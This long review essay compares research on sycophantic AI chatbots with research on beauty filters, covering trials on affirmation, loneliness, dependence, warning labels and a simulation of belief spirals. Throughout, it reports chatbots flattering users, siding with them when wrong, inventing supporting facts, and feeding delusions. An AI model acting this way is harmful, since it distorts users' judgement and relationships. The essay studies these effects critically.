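The trial's most interesting result is the small difference in satisfaction with social interactions. On a seven-point scale, people with the affirming chatbot averaged 5.51 and people with the neutral one 5.70. The researchers had planned this measure in advance but labelled it exploratory, so it was not one of the trial's four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for asking people over AI differed between the two groups. If the chatbot had made ordinary company feel cold by comparison, we might also expect people to feel less understood by others, but the researchers did not detect this.

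It is also unclear whether satisfaction fell. The 0.19-point difference is between two groups that both used a chatbot, so the affirming chatbot may have made people less satisfied, or talking through problems with the neutral one may have improved their relationships. The researchers can't check this against the group without a chatbot, because they measured satisfaction in the weekly surveys and that group filled in only the first and last ones.

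Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the result to a contrast effect. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the affirming chatbot. In a mediation analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference on its own. The researchers conclude that people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

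This explanation is plausible, but the analysis supports it less than it seems to, because the advantage is one rating minus another. The chatbot clearly changed how understood people felt by the AI, but had no detectable effect on how understood they felt by other people. Satisfaction with one's social life probably depends mostly on feeling understood by other people. The advantage therefore changes with the chatbot and is also related to satisfaction, so it would seem to link the chatbot to satisfaction even if there were no link. This would also explain why feeling understood by the AI had no effect when the researchers analysed it separately.

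Bad advice is another possible explanation. The affirming chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots', and people were more inclined to follow it. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she is tired of helping her sister move house, and it supports her decision to cancel. If her sister is then cool towards her for a week, she will be less satisfied with her social life even if her standards haven't changed.

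The study in which people imagined talking to a friend is harder to explain this way. They answered right after the chatbot conversation, before they could act on any advice, and they already expected talking to the friend to take more effort. That effect was also small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was in the same direction as the trial's. Together, the two results make the third prediction the best supported of the three.

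If this is a contrast effect, it would be an unusual one in filter research. It is as if people who used a beauty filter every other day stayed content with their own faces but began to find their friends slightly less attractive.

### Why people choose the affirming chatbot

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots for three turns each, without telling them which was which, and then choose one to continue with. The affirming chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. The result didn't depend on which chatbot people had tried first or what they had talked about.

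People who picked the affirming chatbot were especially likely to say it had understood them best, and they found it easier to talk to than those who picked the challenging one did. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. So the majority did not pick the affirming chatbot because they mistook it for the most informative one. When the researchers had asked a different group what they wanted from AI, being understood mattered much less to them than it did with friends, but most people who tried the chatbots chose the one that made them feel understood.

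The other experiments found a similar preference. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15 percent better and were 13 percent more willing to use the affirming chatbot again. They also trusted its competence and morality more. The alternative was a chatbot that called their behaviour morally unacceptable, so these results aren't very surprising. The choice among three chatbots is better evidence, because people could have picked a neutral one and most didn't. But 45 percent chose something other than affirmation, and a preference after three turns may not last for months.

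People also seem to have trouble recognising affirmation as bias. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the affirming chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, about 7 percent of people with the affirming chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or fair, compared with 8 percent of those with the critical one. This could make the affirmation more effective. The researchers say in a reply to Meng, quoted by Simanaitis, that people who considered the AI more objective were more strongly affected by its sycophancy.

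Filter research and chatbot research agree quite well here. People like their filtered images, so one could have guessed that they would also like a chatbot that flatters them. It would have been harder to guess that they would consider the chatbot impartial, since nearly all of Niu's participants noticed that the camera was flattering them.

All these experiments used mostly or entirely American participants. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an outside expert wanted to see whether the results of Cheng and colleagues' study hold in more diverse samples and for other uses of AI. This is reasonable, given how much the results of the filter experiments differed between Chinese students and American adults.

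### The gap between the actual and the ideal self

None of these papers includes the gap between people's actual and ideal selves among its main results. So the first prediction, that praise raises the standard people set for themselves, remains untested, even though it follows most directly from the usual explanation of how filters do harm.

Better-than-average ratings can't fill this gap. Nadia, the writer in the earlier example, could still think she writes a little better than most people after the chatbot's talk of extraordinary stories had convinced her that she ought to be publishing novels. She would give the researchers the same rating as before, even though she was further from her ideal. Measuring how right people feel about a quarrel doesn't fill the gap either, because it concerns what they did rather than who they would like to be.

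The trial offers indirect evidence that three weeks of affirmation did not greatly widen the gap. If it had, Higgins's theory predicts that people with the affirming chatbot would have been more dejected than people with the neutral one, and they weren't. But the conversations were mostly about what to do in everyday situations, and someone who hears that it is fine to skip the gym has little reason to raise their ideals. A chatbot that praises people's talent, looks or intelligence for three weeks could have a different effect.

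## What happens to people who use AI companions and assistants for weeks or months?

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial varied how much a chatbot affirmed people, but most longer-term studies have looked at chatbot use as a whole. In trials of overall use, a few weeks with a chatbot had no clear effect on loneliness, while giving up ChatGPT for two weeks made people slightly less lonely. Surveys that follow people for a year suggest that loneliness leads to chatbot use more reliably than chatbot use leads to loneliness. These studies of overall use can't isolate the effect of validation, because chatbots also answer questions, fill time and keep people company.

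### Giving people a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use, even though the trial produced more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

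However, everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the groups would still have looked alike if four weeks of use had made all of them a little lonelier. The trial also provides little evidence about validation, because it varied how the chatbot sounded and what people talked about, but not how readily the chatbot took their side.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika, a popular companion AI, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about three times out of four.

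Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those people reported a greater impact on their relationships. That impact could be good or bad. People rated the effect from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers counted the distance from 4, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped their friendships (7) got the same score as someone who thought it had greatly harmed them (1). The ratings also reflect only what people believed, which may differ from what happened to their friendships.

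Replika differs from a word game in so many ways that the trial can't isolate the effect of validation either. Its companionship might make people less lonely while its flattery makes them more impatient with their friends, and the two effects could cancel out.

The trial that comes closest to testing validation used Sam, a chatbot that researchers had instructed to listen, validate feelings and show care. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text Sam, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam felt less negative after chatting than the journal writers did after writing, but they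 ended the two weeks just as lonely.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students did show much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A simpler explanation is that another student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details to stay in touch. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam.

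Sam's users did not end up lonelier than the journal writers, though we might expect them to if two weeks of validation made other people seem cold. But the trial had no chatbot that listened without validating, so Sam's companionship could have offset some harm from the validation. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and Li's co-author Elizabeth Dunn points out that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

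### Taking ChatGPT away

People who try a new chatbot for a few weeks may not use it the way someone who has had one for years does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, therefore took AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

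The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference after giving up AI for two weeks | p |
|---|---|---|
| loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| support from other people | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
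| loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.10 means that the average person who gave up AI for two weeks was less lonely than about 54 percent of those who gave it up for a day. The two groups did not differ detectably in emotional state or general well-being.

More people dropped out of the one-day group, which could bias the result. About 86 percent of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the trial, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, probably because people could earn a bonus of $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. If the extra people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, their absence would make giving up AI look better than it was. By a rough calculation, they would have to have been about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely to account for the whole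 effect, which is implausible, but a difference of less than 0.1 would be enough to push the p-value above 0.05. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for the dropouts and got similar estimates.

Participants also knew what they had given up, so those who had just gone two weeks without ChatGPT may have expected to feel closer to other people and answered accordingly. The comparison group was asked to give it up for a day, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a day is much less of an achievement than two weeks. About 19 percent of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at some point during them, which probably made the effect look smaller.

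The effect on loneliness lasted at least two weeks after people could use AI again, though only 442 of the 625 people responded at that point. People in the two-week group said they were using AI less than before, but the records of those who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps people kept up the habit of asking a colleague or calling a friend after the ban ended.

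This may have little to do with validation, since most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2 percent of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking for help. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 8 percent explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, and 19 percent described seeking more contact in general. About 42 percent noticed little or no change in their social lives.

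If this explanation is right, a chatbot that never complimented anyone could make people just as lonely, as long as it was useful for things like recipes. The trial can't rule out a role for validation, because ChatGPT also praises people's emails and business plans. People were perhaps a little more satisfied with their social interactions after giving it up. This could be because its praise had made other people seem cold, but seeing friends more often could have the same effect.

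Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day. Guingrich and Graziano's participants used Replika for only three weeks, so their trial would have missed effects that take months or years to develop.

### Does loneliness lead to chatbot use, or the reverse?

In Ma and colleagues' survey of Chinese women, appearance anxiety predicted later filter use and filter use predicted later anxiety, although lasting insecurity could have produced both links. The closest equivalent for chatbots is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that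 2,149 people took part in at least one survey, but only 979 completed all four. In each round, 26 to 30 percent said they used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice about their lives.

People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for these purposes four months later, and people whose use had increased felt more isolated four months after that. This looks like the filter loop, but Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

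Dunn said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the path from chatbots to loneliness is the more surprising and important finding. It is also the less certain one. The single question may have picked up a real change that the broader measure was too slow to register, or the link may have appeared by chance, which is more likely in an exploratory study with several measures. Folk and Dunn urge caution for this reason.

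A second study followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of them and then 439 of the same people about a year later. They conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, but this is a weaker result than it sounds. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second (−0.03, p = 0.51). Instead, the researchers multiplied two links:

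1. People who used chatbots heavily in the first survey tended to do so in the second (0.43).
2. People who used chatbots heavily in the second survey had slightly lower well-being in that same survey (about −0.08).

The product of the two links is about −0.03. The first link covers a year, but the second relates use and well-being measured in the same survey. Suppose a man loses his job in the spring, becomes unhappy and starts talking to his favourite chatbot character every night. By the autumn survey he is a heavy user with low well-being, although the chatbot did not cause his unhappiness. Controlling for his well-being a year earlier doesn't solve this problem, because he was fine then. The model also had no path from earlier well-being to later use, so the study could not show whether unhappy people became heavier users.

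Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower well-being mainly to a lack of human company. Heavy users spent less time with other people (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people started spending less time with others after taking up chatbots or already spent little time with them.

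About 63 percent of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Losing heavy users with high well-being could exaggerate any link between heavy use and unhappiness, because they are the best evidence against one. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but acknowledge that no such correction can remove the problem entirely.

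The table compares these results with Ma and colleagues' findings on filters.

| Study and measure | Did feeling worse predict more use later? | Did more use predict feeling worse later? |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: beauty filters and appearance anxiety | yes (0.28) | yes (0.45) |
| Folk and Dunn: chatbots and emotional isolation | yes | yes |
| Folk and Dunn: chatbots and social connection | yes | not detectably |
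| Zhang and colleagues: Character.AI and well-being | no test | not directly (−0.03) |

In both cases, people who feel bad seem to turn to the technology, but the evidence that it makes them feel worse is less consistent. The three-round study of adolescents, for example, did not find that appearance-related activity online made them feel worse.

The similarity doesn't show that filters and validation work alike, since people also turn to alcohol and television when they feel bad. Folk and Dunn asked how often people used chatbots socially. Zhang and colleagues asked how intensively people used them, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. Neither study measured how often the chatbots agreed with people, so a companion that argued with its users would have counted the same as one that flattered them.

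### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs and being distressed when it is unavailable. A few weeks of assigned use have not produced it so far, though validation could plausibly encourage it. In a 2024 experiment, 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks to discuss things like stress and personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported becoming more dependent.

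Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 of these 149 people again a year later. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the two groups did not differ detectably in dependence, loneliness or problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. The people who didn't return had been younger and more impulsive, and 74 percent of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47 percent of those who did. If such people are more prone to dependence, the follow-up would have missed many of the most likely cases.

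People's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use better than the five weeks of use they were assigned. Each standard deviation increase in people's desire to use AI for company was associated with a score 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. The figure was 0.31 for escaping from problems, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical purposes. The differences between these four figures could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that using AI for company is riskier than using it for practical purposes.

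Suh and colleagues think the risk comes from starting to use AI for emotional purposes, because people who did so at the follow-up scored much higher on problematic use (a correlation of 0.69). But the two questionnaires overlap. The one for emotional use includes using AI "to manage my feelings", and the one for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who agrees with the first will often agree with the second, whether or not their use is out of control. The researchers also didn't measure problematic use before the follow-up, so some people may have had the problem from the start.

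Loneliness at the start of the 2024 experiment did not predict problematic use the following year (a correlation of 0.03), although people with problematic use at the follow-up were lonelier at that point (0.29). Folk and Dunn found that isolated people later used chatbots more, but the two studies may both be right, because a lonely person can chat more without losing control of it. With only 114 people, the true correlation between initial loneliness and later problematic use could also be as high as 0.2.

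Serious problems were rare. Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody scored 4 or higher. The study therefore mostly compares people who have a slight problem with people who have none.

Photo editing can become a habit because it brings relief, as Wick and Keel found when students edited pictures without posting them. Sam also brought relief, but few students kept texting it after the trial, and those who had texted another student were more likely to continue. So feeling better after a chat doesn't always create a habit, at least among students with classmates nearby. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. This comes from a one-time survey, though, so they may have been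 unhappier before they started.

### Delusional spirals

The most serious reported cases are delusional spirals, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone convinced of something outlandish. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said they had suffered psychological harm, or whose families said so. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. One began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

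The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the topic in 37.5 percent of their messages. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The researchers had the AI model Gemini label the messages and checked 560 of its labels by hand. Its labels matched the majority of human raters' labels 78 percent of the time, so the 37.5 percent is approximate. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model whose update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

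If the praise contributed to these delusions, it did so in a way that filter research would not predict. These chat logs are an extreme example of people coming to believe the praise. Someone who believes they have made a historic discovery has an inflated view of their actual self, not a sense of falling short of an ideal. In body dysmorphic disorder, the severe condition that people associate with filters, a person instead sees flaws that others barely notice.

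They don't show that the praise came first, however. A user who announces a new theory of physics invites a reply about how important it would be. The researchers found that conversations tended to continue for longer after messages ascribing grand significance, but people already absorbed in a grand idea would probably hear more about its importance and talk for longer anyway.

### Why the chat logs cannot give a rate of harm

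To calculate how often chatbots cause delusions, we need to know how many people have been harmed and how many people use chatbots. Moore and colleagues' sample can't provide either number. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had told their stories to journalists. The researchers also excluded chat logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't estimate an ordinary user's risk from the fact that all 19 participants had them.

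A larger collection of cases also can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. If the project knew of every case, about 3 users in 10 million would be affected. If it knew of only one case in a thousand, there would be 300,000 cases, or about 3 in 10,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Some of these people might have developed delusions anyway, so even a complete count would not show how many cases chatbots had caused.

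The 37.5 percent is how often chatbots gave grand praise to people who had delusions, so we can't use it to estimate how often people who receive such praise develop delusions. To see whether the praise is even associated with delusions, we would need the same figure for people who talk to chatbots just as much and remain well. A figure of 2 percent would make the praise look suspicious, while 35 percent would do little to explain why these 19 people became ill. Moore and colleagues did not study such a group, and they point out that the behaviours they counted also occur in conversations without delusions.

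Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues study the question of cause with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot. They vary how sycophantic the chatbot is. In their simulations, sycophancy can make even this user very confident in a false belief, much as chosen examples misled players in Batista and Griffiths' number game. This makes it more plausible that sycophancy contributed to some of the real cases, but a simulation can't show how many.

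## Does it help to know that the image or the praise is not accurate?

Anyone who switches on a beauty filter knows that the picture isn't accurate, and many people know that chatbots flatter, but this knowledge protects them less than one might hope. Labels on idealised photos and warnings about flattery can lower people's opinion of the source, but they haven't reliably reduced the effect of the photos or flattery on how people see themselves. Showing people what the flattering version leaves out looks more promising, although this is harder to do for a conversation than for a photo.

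### Labels on photos

The slimming-filter experiment suggests that knowing an image is inaccurate isn't enough to protect people, because those who fared worst had used the filter on themselves and knew the image was altered.

Some lawmakers have nevertheless relied on labels, hoping that a woman who knows a model's waist is fake won't compare her own with it. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* describes a 2012 Israeli law that requires labels on retouched photos, along with similar proposals in France, Australia and the United Kingdom.

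In 2018, Jasmine Fardouly and Elise Holland tested whether it helps to be told that idealised social media photos are unrealistic. The photos made young women less satisfied with their bodies whether or not comments beneath them gave this warning. The comments did lower participants' opinion of the woman in the photos.

A label may fail because it doesn't tell viewers what the real person looks like. *Altered Images* (2016) describes an experiment in which more than half of the participants didn't notice that someone had whitened the teeth or removed the wrinkles in a photo. Many of those who did notice couldn't say what had changed. People who believed that photos are often altered were no better at spotting the changes. So someone who reads a label still has only the altered face to compare herself with, and has to guess how much the editing changed it.

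### Showing the original

"Ideal versus real" posts put an idealised picture next to an unedited one, so viewers don't have to guess what was changed. In *The "ideal versus real" social media posts increase female adults' body appreciation*, Liu, Miedzobrodzka and Veldhuis (2025) randomly assigned 265 women to see either these pairs or only idealised posts, as pictures or as videos. Women who saw the pairs appreciated their own bodies more afterwards than before. Pictures and videos worked equally well, and the women's weight relative to their height made no detectable difference.

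However, body appreciation also rose slightly among women who saw only the idealised posts. They may have found the posts inspiring, or people may just give somewhat higher answers the second time. The unedited pictures can account only for any increase beyond that, and the experiment measured it right after the women saw the posts.

It is also unclear whether the method would work for a person's own filtered selfie. A stranger's unedited photo shows that the standard was unrealistic, which makes the viewer's own body look better by comparison. But an unedited selfie shows the user's own face. If filters do harm because the real face looks worse next to the improved one, showing the two side by side could increase that harm.

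### Knowing that everyone edits

Media literacy programmes try to teach people to see through idealised images in general. In Ma and colleagues' survey of Chinese women, those who knew more about how people alter such images tended to have less appearance anxiety (a correlation of −0.44) and to use filters less (−0.47). The researchers also expected this knowledge to weaken the link between appearance anxiety and fear of other people's judgement, but found no reliable sign that it did. They estimate that their study had only about a 62 percent chance of detecting this effect, so the effect may still exist.

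In an unplanned analysis, fear of judgement helped to explain why anxious women later used more filters, but only among women with higher media literacy. The indirect effect was 0.08 for women one standard deviation above average in media literacy and about zero for those one standard deviation below. Ma and colleagues suggest that a woman who knows how much everyone else edits their photos may worry more about being the only one who doesn't.

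That is plausible, but the same pattern did not appear for seeking beauty advice or seeking likes. Women with low media literacy already tended to use filters a lot, so there may have been less room for fear to increase their use. Until someone replicates the result, it is a reason to test media literacy lessons before relying on them, but it is not evidence that they backfire.

### Telling people that the reply came from an AI

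In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read an AI-written reply about a conflict. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its replies were worse. Yet an affirming reply had about the same effect on how right they felt, and on how willing they were to make amends, whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction, but labeling the reply as AI-written clearly didn't eliminate the effect.

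Another of their experiments compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to either outcome. This suggests that hearing they did nothing wrong sways people regardless of the chatbot's tone. Making a chatbot less gushing without changing its verdicts would probably not solve the problem.

Source labels do affect how comforting a reply feels. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which an AI wrote all the replies, but people found them more empathetic when they were labelled as human-written. An AI label might therefore make a chatbot's sympathy a little less appealing without making its judgement less persuasive.

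### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, compared telling people that a chatbot is an AI with also warning them that it may flatter them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also said that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

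The table shows how each group differed from people who saw no label, in standard deviations.

| What people rated | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust in the chatbot's morality | no more than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| the chatbot's objectivity | no more than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| being in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
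| willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI label had no detectable effect, which isn't surprising, since people who open a chatbot already know it's an AI. The two flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but had no statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The results support this less clearly than the title suggests. The warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's feeling of being right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09. The researchers had decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 would be too small to matter, but their data can't rule out improvements of about 0.20 in how right people felt.

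Even 0.20 would be modest, though. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, affirmation made people feel more right than criticism did, by about 0.6 standard deviations by a rough calculation. So labels seem to be weak for chatbots as well as for photos. In both cases, people thought less of the woman on Instagram or the chatbot, but remained about as susceptible to the photos or the affirmation.

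The warnings also didn't change how understood people felt by the chatbot. If feeling understood is what made people less satisfied with others in the three-week trial, a warning would do little to prevent that, although the label experiment didn't measure satisfaction with others.

Dan Jurafsky, senior author on Cheng and colleagues' study, told Stanford's news service that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. The third banner gave a similar warning and worked no better than the second. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept such a warning in general but assume it applies to others. Flattery can also be hard to spot for someone expecting gushing compliments. According to Stanford, the chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language instead.

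### Why warnings work better against persuasion

Warnings about AI can work when a chatbot is trying to persuade people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. A short warning that chatbots can have motives to persuade and may present one-sided information roughly halved how much people's views changed. The pooled reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

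The most likely reason for the better result is that the chatbot argued against people's existing opinions, except when those opinions were near the middle of the scale. The warning therefore gave people a reason to keep their opinions. A warning about flattery instead has to make people doubt a conclusion they like.

The topic doesn't seem to explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study of political discussions in which warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic AI caused. The method may explain part of it. Orchinik and Rand measured each person's views before and after the conversation, while the flattery experiment asked only afterwards. Measuring both times makes small effects easier to detect.

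More active training may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model became harder for AI to persuade. They also reported knowing more about AI, but this did not explain their resistance. Perhaps the role-play gave them a habit of questioning AI replies, which a questionnaire about knowledge wouldn't measure. The study tested persuasion, so we don't yet know whether the exercise would help against praise.

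### Could a perfectly rational person see through it?

People in these experiments may have ignored the warnings because they enjoyed the praise. The simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* remove that possibility by pairing the chatbot with an ideal Bayesian user, who has no vanity and updates beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. Suppose the question is whether vaccines are safe, and the correct answer is yes. Each round of conversation has four steps.

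1. The user voices one of the two views. At the start, they consider both equally likely, so they are as likely to voice one as the other. Later, they voice the view they find more probable more often.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random. A sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the view the user just voiced, and in one version the chatbot can make it up.
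4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting this 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that sticks to true facts needs only one of its two facts to support the user, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

so the user hears support for the false view 64 percent of the time. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each time. After 12 more facts for the false view than against it, this user is over 99 percent sure of it.

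The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The more often the chatbot was sycophantic, the more often unsuspecting users became at least 99 percent sure of the false view. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, this happened in half the conversations.

The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot works but has to infer from its replies how often it is sycophantic. To help explain why this user can still go wrong, the table shows how much the chatbot's agreement should count for someone who already knows the rate. Each value is the number by which that person should multiply the odds of their stated view when the chatbot supports it. A value of 1 means the support is no evidence.

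| Sycophantic replies | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| half | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| all | 1.00 | 1.31 |

If the chatbot always invents support, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right, and an informed user soon notices that its replies follow their own opinions. But if only half of the replies are sycophantic, agreement is still some evidence, and the user can't tell which replies are honest. A long run of agreement could mean that the user is right or that the chatbot is flattering them, and an unlucky run can make it look much more likely that they are right. In the simulations, when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, informed users became sure of the false view more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. From 60 percent upward, the risk declined.

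Sycophancy is harder to detect in a chatbot that reports only true facts. Its support is always some evidence, because it can cite a supporting fact only if it has found one. The risk to informed users kept rising as this chatbot became more sycophantic, and it misled them more often than the chatbot that could invent facts.

Still, knowing about sycophancy made these users far less likely than unsuspecting users to become 99 percent sure of something false. If their beliefs follow the rules of probability and their picture of the chatbot is accurate, this can happen in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible.

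The simulations show that selective replies can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, but they don't measure how often this happens to real people. The researchers chose the numbers in the simulations arbitrarily, although they report that the overall pattern does not depend much on them. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas a real person can ask a doctor. A person who ignores everything the chatbot says would also be safer than the simulated user.

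Real people can also suspect flattery without discounting it, which an ideal Bayesian would never do. The researchers cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who was convinced he had made a mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions continued to worsen.

### What would an unedited photo be for a chatbot?

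A warning about a chatbot's flattery is like a "retouched" label on a photo, because it doesn't show people what an honest reply would have been. That reply is harder to provide than an unedited photo, since a user who asks about a quarrel has no original version of events that everyone would accept.

It might help to show users what the chatbot would say to the other side. The man who shouted at his brother could ask it to judge the quarrel as his brother would describe it. If it sides with the brother too, the man can see how little its approval means. For creative work, the equivalent might be a list of the chatbot's other verdicts. Nadia would probably take "extraordinary" less seriously if she knew the chatbot had said the same about nearly every story that week.

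The best evidence for this approach comes from Batista and Griffiths' number game, in which random examples made players much less overconfident. But the game has a right answer and players have little emotional stake in it, so researchers still need to test the approach on real conflicts.

Users can also get a less flattering answer by changing how they ask. Research published by the UK's AI Security Institute found that models are much more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, especially if the statements sound certain. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. "Was I wrong to shout at my brother?" should therefore get a more honest reply than "I had every right to shout at him."

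But people may not welcome the honest version. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a chatbot designed to be objective 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. Their ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic. Someone used to that tone could easily misread an accurate answer as rude.

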